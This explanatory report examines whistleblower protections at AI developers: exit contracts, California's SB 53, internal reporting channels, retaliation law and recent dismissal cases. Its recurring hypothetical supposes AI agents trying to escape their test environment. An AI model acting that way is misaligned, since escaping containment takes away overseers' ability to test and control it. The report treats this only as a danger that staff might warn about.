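Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the federal whistleblower bill, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised contracts and how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. A count of zero could have meant that no employee wanted to disclose anything or that employees were afraid to ask the company for permission.

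The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. Regulatory Oversight describes the Foot Locker order as the first under the rule since Paul Atkins became the agency's chair, so there was none against OpenAI in his first year. The SEC rarely comments on investigations it closes, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined OpenAI's contracts and found no violation, or never examined them.

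### What the law voids and what staff may still fear

A confidentiality clause can't stop an employee in California from reporting a violation of law to the government, and SB 53 extends this protection to covered employees' warnings of catastrophic risk. An employer whose contracts omit notice of the federal trade-secrets immunity loses the right to some damages. But an employee may still be sued for warning about a danger that is legal and falls outside these protections, or for going to a newspaper or a non-profit. One person who signed OpenAI's release wrote on LessWrong that confidentiality agreements restrained researchers more than non-disparagement clauses did.

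Non-disparagement clauses are easier to challenge. Since 2022, California has required that any exit agreement restricting what departing employees may say about workplace conditions also state that they may still disclose unlawful acts. OpenAI's 2024 release contains no such statement, so a departing employee could have argued that the clause was unenforceable. But they would have had to win that argument with their equity at stake, and it would not have helped them criticize conduct that was risky but legal.

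A clause that keeps the agreement secret can't stop an employee from showing it to the SEC as evidence of a securities violation. She may still be unable to show it to colleagues, so each departing employee negotiates alone and may believe that everyone else signed without complaint. The LessWrong post proposed a workaround modeled on companies' announcements that they have received no secret surveillance orders. Former employees who weren't bound would say so publicly. Others' silence would then suggest that they were bound, but only weakly, because people also stay silent out of caution or lack of interest.

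The law is clearest about terms that require consent. The KBR case established that a company can't make staff get permission before they report a possible securities violation to the SEC. OpenAI's release required the chief operating officer's consent for disclosures in general, and required departing staff to notify HR of any legal order to disclose information. Neither term was likely to apply to a voluntary report, because the release had an express exception for agencies. But someone without a lawyer could easily have thought she had to tell the company first, which would have identified her before the agency had read her report.

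Agreements that require arbitration are mostly still lawful. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act voids agreements made in advance to arbitrate retaliation claims under that act, but courts have let employers arbitrate similar claims under Dodd-Frank, and federal law largely prevents states from banning the practice. S.1792 would change this for AI whistleblowers. Under OpenAI's release, the two sides would split the arbitrator's fees and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. California courts usually refuse to make employees share the arbitrator's fees in such cases, but an employee who read only the contract would have expected a large bill.

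No law specifically voids a company's control over share sales. If a company excludes a former employee from a tender offer because she made a protected disclosure, she may have a retaliation claim, but she would have to prove the reason. The company could cite its discretion and wait. She remains at risk of exclusion until she sells her shares or they trade publicly. The signer who wrote about confidentiality had sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with later work. This took some time because chances to sell were rare and OpenAI didn't allow them to donate the equity or give it to another employee.

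### Repairing a clause

The left-hand wording in the table simplifies terms from OpenAI's 2024 release. The right-hand wording is one way to repair them.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | I will not disclose company information without the chief operating officer's consent. | I will protect confidential information, but I may give it to any public authority to report a possible violation of law or a danger to public safety. |
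| Notice | If an authority orders me to disclose information, I will tell HR. | I do not have to ask or tell the company before or after I contact an authority. |
| Criticism | I will not disparage the company. | I may criticize the company if I do not reveal confidential information. |
| Secrecy | I will not disclose the terms of this agreement. | I may show this agreement to anyone. |
| Rewards | I may report to agencies, but I give up any money that results. | I may report to agencies and keep any reward. |
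| Equity | If I break these terms, the company may take back my vested shares. | The company will not cancel my vested shares, or exclude me from a share sale, because I criticized it or contacted an authority. |

Suppose Ruth resigns and wants to tell California's attorney general about the agents that looked for a way out of their test environment. The first version allows this, but she has to work that out from two terms that seem to conflict. One requires consent for any disclosure, and a later one lets her report to agencies. A lawyer would tell her the second applies. If she has seven days to sign and no lawyer, she may read the first term and give up. The repaired version puts the ban and its exception in the same sentence.

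The repaired clause also helps people whom the statutes may not cover, such as the billing engineer who warns California's attorney general about a danger that breaks no law. His employer couldn't sue him for breach of contract or interfere with his vested shares over the warning, but the clause doesn't stop it from firing him.

The company gives up little. It can still sue an employee who sends a model's weights to a rival or an internal memo to a newspaper. If it objects that "a danger to public safety" is vague, it could write "a substantial and specific danger" and keep the rest. Making sure that no other document contradicts the revised one is harder. OpenAI's power over tender offers was in the holding company's documents, so a new exit agreement alone would not have removed it.

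### How outsiders can track contracts

Contracts are one of the few parts of whistleblower protection that outsiders can check directly, if they can get copies. The public saw OpenAI's contracts only because former employees leaked them. A company that registers its shares for a stock-market listing usually has to file its equity plans and standard award forms, so Anthropic's planned listing should make some of its terms public. An auditor would need the documents that staff sign when they join, when they receive equity and when they leave, because one document can undo a good clause in another.

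OpenAI's 2024 release agreement would have passed the obvious first test, which is whether a contract lets staff report to government agencies. To find the problems, an auditor would also have had to ask whether an employee can report without telling the company, keep a reward, criticize the company using public facts, show the agreement to others, and keep and sell her vested equity whatever she says. The deadline for signing is also worth recording.

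When a company withdraws a bad clause, the useful figures are how many people signed it, how many received a written release, and how many of those releases cover every restrictive term. In OpenAI's case, outsiders could only guess at the first figure and had a handful of public statements as evidence for the second. A company could publish all three figures without naming anyone.

The number of enforcement actions is hard to interpret. Regulatory and Compliance counted five SEC actions under Rule 21F-17 in the 2023 fiscal year, whereas the first under Atkins, the new SEC chair, came in May 2026. Companies may have removed the offending terms from their contracts, or the new chair may have different priorities. Staff may also not feel free to speak even when their contracts allow it, and researchers have to measure that in other ways.

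### Terms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's main known policy change is still its May 2024 promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Staff remained bound by confidentiality, and the company has become better at finding leaks. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, emails and documents, to work out which employees could have seen information that reached the press. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies it covered to confirm them. A company is entitled to look for people who leak its secrets, but the same methods could identify an employee who sent a memo to a regulator if the memo later appeared in the press.

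In October 2024 Anthropic added to its safety policy a promise that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that they had signed such a clause. This would meet the contract part of the first demand in the Right to Warn letter. The promise protects only criticism about safety, and staff must still keep confidential information private.

Meta, by contrast, has enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 it obtained an emergency arbitration order that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her case shows that arbitration can be fast when the company requests the order.

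None of these promises or rulings binds Google DeepMind or xAI. A researcher who leaves either company has to rely on her own contract and the law where she works.

Even an ordinary vesting schedule can discourage people from leaving to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, in a post that drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that equity starts to vest after six, so he left two months too early to receive any. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

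## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An employee whose contract lets her speak still needs someone at the company who will read her report and can act on it. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to provide a channel for such reports. The companies' policies go further than the law in some respects and leave out parts of it in others.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously, according to the enacted text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). A covered employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger. Illinois has a very similar requirement, according to Future of Life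 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and response. An anonymous reporter can get these updates only through a system that carries messages both ways, so a suggestion box wouldn't comply. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature because it shows the board what worries staff and lets directors check on whoever runs the channel.

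These intervals are too long for an urgent warning. If Ruth reported the escape attempts today, her first update might arrive just as next month's larger test began, and the directors might not see her report for three months. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and it doesn't require the company to tell the public or the state how many reports it receives.

LawAI points out that the law doesn't define "reasonable". A company could apparently have its in-house lawyers receive the reports, although their duty is to the company, not the person reporting.

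An employee can use the internal reporting channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee who misreads a log could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified her and fired her.

LawAI thinks companies will often be able to find out who made a report through an internal channel. The law doesn't expressly stop them from trying, and identifying the person is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are fewer people to suspect.

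### When the report accuses an executive

SB 53 requires a company to share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception doesn't forbid showing the report to the accused, and it doesn't affect who receives the report first or who investigates it.

Suppose Ruth reports that the chief technology officer told her team to ignore a promise in the company's safety framework. The company must share her report with the other directors and officers at the next quarterly update, but an exception means it doesn't have to share it with him. If he runs the reporting channel, though, he can read the report the day she sends it. And if she writes only that "the company" ignored the promise, the exception may not apply, and he would receive the report with the others.

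Company rules fill some of this gap. Under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, reports went to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework. Reports about that officer went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Meta told Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a process for reporting AI dangers, in which every report would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. An employee with a complaint about that officer would need a different route.

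### OpenAI's two procedures

The most detailed public policy is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which the company expanded from 3 pages to 13 in January. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They can report to a manager, to the compliance, HR or legal teams, or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the compliance team exchange messages with the person reporting. OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that could identify that person.

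OpenAI promises much more to people who report misconduct than to people who raise AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. It then investigates and, barring extenuating circumstances, updates the person who made the report within 30 days. In some kinds of cases, it may also contact that person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

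At OpenAI, the compliance team and subject experts review AI safety concerns, but the company expressly doesn't consider this a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but its policy sets no deadline for that.

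It is unclear which of OpenAI's reporting procedures applies when the company breaks a safety promise. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, as an AI safety concern. But it lists violations of AI law as misconduct, and breaking a published framework violates SB 53. An employee who reports that OpenAI skipped a promised test therefore has a better claim to an investigation and an answer within 30 days if she mentions SB 53.

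OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports to an outside authority in good faith, and it names California's attorney general as a recipient for warnings of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The promise covers the billing engineer, whom SB 53 probably doesn't cover, but he may not be able to enforce it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss people at its discretion.

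AIWI, which had assessed OpenAI's earlier policy, found that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI also lists four measures as SB 53 duties that the policy doesn't mention: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, regular notice of employees' rights, and separate handling of complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI must carry out the first three even if its policy omits them, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update. The fourth goes further than the statute, which only excludes accused officers and directors from receiving the quarterly reports.

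Because anyone at OpenAI can use the Integrity Line, AIWI suggests that the company treats all its employees as covered employees under SB 53. This is optimistic, since a company can open a hotline to everyone without accepting that everyone has the legal right to report dangers even when no law has been broken.

### What the other companies offer

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate, unpublished policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, and since February 2026 they can also ask informally whether something might be a breach. Being able to ask would help Ruth, who may not know whether the escape attempts broke any of the company's promises. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for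 harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct, which describes several reporting channels and bans retaliation. Meta publishes a summary of its policy but shows the full version only to its personnel.

xAI hasn't published a policy either. It described its system in a July 2025 survey by Future of Life Institute: HR ran it, management had to approve each investigation, and nobody could report anonymously. The policy covered safety concerns, but xAI didn't tick the box for breaches of its own safety framework. These answers predate SB 53, and xAI may have changed its system since then. It almost certainly has to offer an anonymous process now, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

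The AI Safety Index names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, though it doesn't score Microsoft. None of the five companies in the table below publishes them.

The table combines the companies' own documents and survey answers with the index's findings up to June 2026. "None found" means the index gave a score of zero, which it also does when a company has disclosed nothing.

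| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only for its safety framework | General code of conduct | Summary only | No |
| Who may report | Staff and contractors; former staff in the EU | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Staff and extended workforce | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Current employees |
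| On what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Framework breaches; other misconduct under the private policy | Lawbreaking, code and framework breaches | Lawbreaking, framework breaches, safety concerns | Lawbreaking and safety concerns |
| To whom | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer, hotline | Several channels, one for complaints about executives | Several channels; separate AI process in development | HR or a public authority |
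| Anonymous, with replies | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | No |
| Deadlines | For misconduct only | None found | No firm deadline found | None found | None |
| Reporter can appeal | No | None found | Partly | None found | None found |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Published statistics | No | No | No | No | No |

### The campaign for published policies

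In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, rates the five companies in the table and the French developer Mistral at three levels:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy and makes a general statement against retaliation.
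- Level 1: it publishes the policy, including who may report, how it investigates and when it replies.
- Level 2: it publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

When the campaign began, only OpenAI had reached Level 1. Anthropic published its partial policy that December, and AIWI then counted two of six companies as having published policies. But in mid-2026, AIWI's rating table still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1. Either answer is defensible while Anthropic keeps its broader policy private. No company has reached Level 2.

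The campaign's effect is unclear. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, nine months before the campaign began. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but California had already passed SB 53, which required an anonymous channel starting two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The law didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy, so the campaign may still have influenced that decision.

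Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so outsiders can't ask it for its side. Transformer also asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta whether they would publish their policies, but neither replied.

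### Scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index has three whistleblowing items, which cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The institute judges the policy's quality by rating 29 features from 0 to 10, using standards that include the EU's Whistleblower Directive. These features cover reporting channels, protections, investigations, oversight of the whistleblowing system, and rules specific to AI safety.

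In July 2026, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. A panel of seven outside experts grades each company's governance, considering all three items and the company's legal structure. It gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The gaps between the top three scores are too small to mean much. OpenAI received a zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although its policy offers this. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages, so changing this zero to a 10 would raise OpenAI to about 5.6, level with Google. The index also overrates OpenAI on prompt replies, giving it full marks although it sets deadlines only for misconduct and not for AI safety concerns.

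Some scores also depend on what companies report about themselves. The survey asked whether policies protect staff who go to outsiders ("e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups") when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, then added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Outside the EU, its policy promises protection only for reports to public authorities. An employee who relied on the survey answer might have sent a memo to a safety non-profit without the policy's protection.

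The index is more reliable in identifying practices that all the companies lack. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its reporting system works, having outsiders certify it, and checking for retaliation for a year after a case closes.

### Signs that a channel works

A company can publish a good policy for a channel that its staff are afraid to use. According to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI started its Integrity Line hotline in April 2024, when the company was still giving departing employees exit papers that threatened their vested equity. Meta's policy scores almost as well as OpenAI's, but according to the index, Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

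Some deterrents to reporting would not appear in a company's written policy. According to AIWI, at least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken a training course on internal whistleblowing. This is only one person's account, but if it is accurate, employees there who were considering a report had a good reason to skip the course.

Figures on how people use the channel would be better evidence, as long as outsiders read them together. Imagine two AI companies with 4,000 employees each:

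| Measure over one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 4 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Share made anonymously | 50% | 100% |
| Share that investigators substantiated | 40% | 0% |
| Median time to close a case | 35 days | 3 days |
| Staff who can name the channel in an anonymous survey | 85% | 30% |

Company A probably has a better reporting channel than Company B, even though it has more confirmed problems. Most of Company B's staff don't know where to report. It received only four complaints, all anonymous, and closed them in three days without confirming any. Even at Company A, half of the people who reported problems chose to stay anonymous, though a change in that share over several years would be more informative than a single figure.

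A company could make its reporting numbers look better by counting every complaint about a rude manager, so outsiders would need a separate count of AI safety concerns. At OpenAI, these concerns don't lead to a formal investigation, so "substantiated" wouldn't describe their outcomes. A better measure would be how often a concern changed a decision, for example by delaying a release or adding a test.

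Evidence from other industries suggests that many internal reports can be a good sign. A 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so benefits from this finding. The correlation also doesn't prove that reporting prevented the fines, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

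AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Of the companies that had lost money to misconduct, a third said they had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. Companies can't count losses they never discovered, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither source covers risks like a dangerous AI model, where the best outcome is that no damage occurs.

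Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Among AI developers, Anthropic is probably closest to doing this. It has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI reports that Anthropic informally shared some information about the channel's use during a review with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

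The index suggests another benchmark, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could meet this benchmark even if 30% of staff disagreed, and that 30% might include most of the safety team. Companies should publish the result for safety staff separately if the group is large enough to keep individual answers private.

### Whether to report inside first

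The best reason to report inside first is speed. Ruth's manager could decide this afternoon to postpone the larger test, while the attorney general's office would first have to find someone who understands her logs. Her colleagues may also know something she doesn't, for example that an engineer fixed the test environment last week. An internal report also creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which makes it harder for managers to deny knowing later.

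Most whistleblowers seem to report internally first. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the problem within their organisations. A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, observes that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they approached the media.

But an internal report can expose the person who makes it to retaliation. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This figure isn't directly comparable with the three-quarters, which counts only people whose tips earned an award. If both described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25 ≈ 6.3). It is still believable that they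 face more retaliation, since an employer can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. AIWI notes that the center's leader, Stephen Kohn, is a whistleblower lawyer, and lawyers like him earn fees when clients take cases to agencies that pay awards. His advice also fits fraud better than AI safety, because a regulator can recover stolen money years later but can't undo an AI model's escape from a test scheduled for next month.

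The company may also bury the concern, since its own staff decide what the report means and when to close it. At OpenAI, the reporter has no right to appeal if the compliance team concludes that the appropriate people have already made the decision. AIWI adds that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over an investigation. If a court accepted the claim, the reporter might not be able to use the company's records of her complaint in a retaliation case.

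AIWI suggests that employees consider whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether fixing it would suit the managers' interests. If Ruth's managers haven't seen the logs, she should probably tell them first. If they have seen them and decided to go ahead, another internal report may do little except identify her as the person who objects.

California law can protect both an internal report and a report to the attorney general, in either order. She could report internally today and send the same facts to the attorney general in two weeks if nobody has postponed the test. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before taking any of these steps. The lawyer could also tell her which logs she may keep. OpenAI, for example, treats taking documents outside its systems as theft "unless protected by law".

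## How retaliation is proved, and the cases so far

If Ruth's company fires her after she reports the escape attempts, she will have to show that her report contributed to the firing. California puts much of the burden of proof on the company, but only if the law protects her report. Several AI employees who say they lost their jobs for speaking up would have trouble showing that the law protected what they said.

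### What a worker has to prove

A retaliation claim normally has four elements:

1. The worker made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. The employer did something that harmed her.
4. The disclosure helped cause the harm.

California's Supreme Court made the disclosure element easier to meet in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023). A nightclub employee had complained to the owner that he owed her wages, which he presumably knew. The court held that a report of a violation counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Ruth's email could therefore count even though her manager had already read the logs.

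An employee who uses an anonymous hotline is harder to punish, but if her manager does retaliate, she first has to prove that he had worked out who she was. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, helps a little because it also covers an employer who believes that an employee has reported something or may do so. A company that fires someone because it expects her to call the attorney general can't defend itself by showing that she never called.

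Harm is easy to show when a company has dismissed an employee, but harder when it has given her best project to a colleague or failed to promote her. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI, could have cited only the threat to his shares as harm.

### Who has to prove what

Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for reporting a problem, so causation is usually the hardest element to prove. California splits the burden of proof for claims under section 1102.5. The worker has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's decision. The report doesn't have to be the main reason.

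If she succeeds, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing. To meet that standard, it must show that its account is highly probable. SB 53 sets the same standards for covered employees' claims.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruth's report contributed to her dismissal and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Ruth wins, because 60% meets her burden of proof but not the company's, which is higher. If she instead had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report, she would lose, because the judge puts the chance of that at 40%.

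Workers don't have to prove that the company's stated reason is false, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint company, reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. The company said it fired him for poor sales, and he had missed his targets. He could still win if his report was part of the reason and the company couldn't show that it would have fired him for his sales alone.

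Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal law on securities fraud, divides the burden in the same way. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that workers suing under it don't have to show that the employer intended to retaliate. S.1792 would extend the same approach to AI workers nationwide because it uses the aviation rules.

A company that meets its burden of proof wins outright, even if the report contributed to the dismissal. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on when the company first considered dismissing the employee and what it recorded at the time.

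### California's 90-day presumption

SB 497, a California law in force since 1 January 2024, creates a presumption in favor of a worker's retaliation claim if her employer acts against her within 90 days of her protected activity. The employer can rebut that presumption.

The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which bans retaliation for conduct protected by several other parts of the code, including the chapter that contains section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter that section 98.6 doesn't list. A report that the company has broken its safety framework should therefore get the presumption, but a warning about a danger that breaks no law probably doesn't. This is another reason for Ruth to name the promise her company is about to break.

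The earlier example, in which Ruth reports in March and loses her job in May, might look like this with dates:

- **2 March 2026:** Ruth emails her manager that agents have tried to leave the test environment and that the company hasn't suspended it, as its framework promised.
- **9 March:** The manager forwards her email to the research director, who is planning a reorganisation.
- **15 May (day 74):** The company dismisses Ruth and 11 others in the reorganisation.
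- **31 May (day 90):** The presumption period ends.

Ruth's email reported a violation to someone with authority over her. The forwarded copy shows that the director knew about it, and her dismissal came within the 90 days. She doesn't need further evidence of his motives to begin her case.

SB 497 doesn't specify how much evidence the company needs to rebut the presumption. A court might require the company only to produce evidence of a genuine reorganisation. Ruth would then have to prove, without the presumption, that her report contributed to her losing her job. She could still use the forwarded email and the dates. If she succeeded, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that she would have lost her job anyway.

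A January budget that already lists all 12 jobs, including Ruth's, would be strong evidence for the company. If it lists only 11 and the director added Ruth's on 20 March, the company would struggle to defend itself.

If her employer had waited until 1 June, day 91, Ruth would have lost the presumption but not her claim. She could have used the same evidence, and an email suggesting that HR wait until June would have strengthened her case. A new protected report could start a new 90-day period. That gives an employee who expects to lose her job a reason to file a weak report, but the January list would defeat her claim if she filed it in March.

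### Why a dismissal after a warning isn't proof

Some employees who raise a safety concern lose their jobs soon afterward by coincidence. A hypothetical company has 4,000 employees, dismisses 5% of them each year and never retaliates. If 800 employees raise a concern during the year and are dismissed at the same rate as everyone else, about 10 of them will lose their jobs within 90 days of raising it (800 × 0.05 × 90/365 ≈ 10). All 10 could sincerely believe that the company had punished them.

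Timing is even weaker evidence for safety staff. Raising concerns is their daily work, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come soon after a warning. The presumption determines only who has to produce evidence first, so it doesn't establish why the company acted.

Better evidence would show how the company treated people who did the same thing but hadn't raised concerns, whether it followed its usual procedure, or whether its explanation changed. Most of this evidence is in the company's files, and a worker usually has to bring a claim to see them.

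### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Silicon UK, OpenAI fired the two after an internal investigation, but it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

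Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. The company admonished him for this and then looked for a reason to fire him. The leak it settled on was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers months earlier, which he says contained nothing confidential. He says the company explicitly told him that it wouldn't have fired him without the memo.

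Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not responded to Aschenbrenner's account more than a week after it appeared. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

If Aschenbrenner could prove what the company told him, he would have unusually good evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could still argue that it fired him for other reasons, including the leak. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, which might have lost him goodwill but wasn't a report of wrongdoing.

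The bigger problem is that the memo may not have been legally protected. In 2024, California protected reports of lawbreaking, and a company can have weak security without breaking a law. SB 53 was still more than a year and a half from taking effect. Aschenbrenner might therefore prove that OpenAI fired him over the memo and still lose. He isn't publicly known to have filed a claim. Workers generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, so he would have until spring 2027.

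Izmailov isn't publicly known to have said that OpenAI punished him for raising a warning, so his dismissal doesn't count as a retaliation case, although he had worked on safety and lost his job at the same time.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim is the only person in these cases known to have sued. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the suit he filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026 against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX. He seeks damages for alleged retaliation and wrongful discharge.

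Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. According to his complaint, Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly for safety, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safety mechanisms that Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

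SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim's dismissal, so he has to rely on older law. Under section 1102.5, a warning only that Grok was dangerous wouldn't have been enough. This is probably why his lawyers allege in the complaint that he warned xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

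xAI could reply that Kim was predicting violations, not reporting any, and that he and Ba simply disagreed about how to build a product. A court would need to know which laws Kim thought the company was breaking or about to break, and what he actually told Ba. If xAI had dismissed him in January 2026 instead, he might also have argued that he was a covered employee who warned of a catastrophic risk, without having to name a law.

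Kim's account is stronger on knowledge and timing. Ba had heard his complaints directly. A presentation to the company's leaders could also be a protected disclosure, and section 1102.5 prohibits an employer from punishing someone for what he may be about to disclose. But Kim would have to show that he planned to report violations in the presentation, and xAI may have evidence that Ba had decided to dismiss him before anyone scheduled it.

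Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced him as its new president. The timing may have pressured the company, but it isn't evidence about why Ba fired him nine months earlier. As of early December 2026, no ruling or settlement had been confirmed.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior executive who had objected to "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexual conversations. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired her within weeks of her objection and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

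A dismissal within weeks would fall inside California's 90-day period, but the presumption applies only if she made a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 might protect her if she warned that the feature would unlawfully expose children to sexual material, but probably not if she argued only that the launch was unwise. SB 53 had just taken effect, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover this kind of harm.

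If her objection was protected, the date of the male employee's discrimination complaint would matter a great deal. OpenAI would have a good defence if he complained before she opposed the launch and the company normally dismisses people for similar conduct. Her case would be stronger if HR began looking for complaints about her only after she objected. Even if the complaint was genuine, the company may have treated her more harshly than it would have treated a supporter of the launch.

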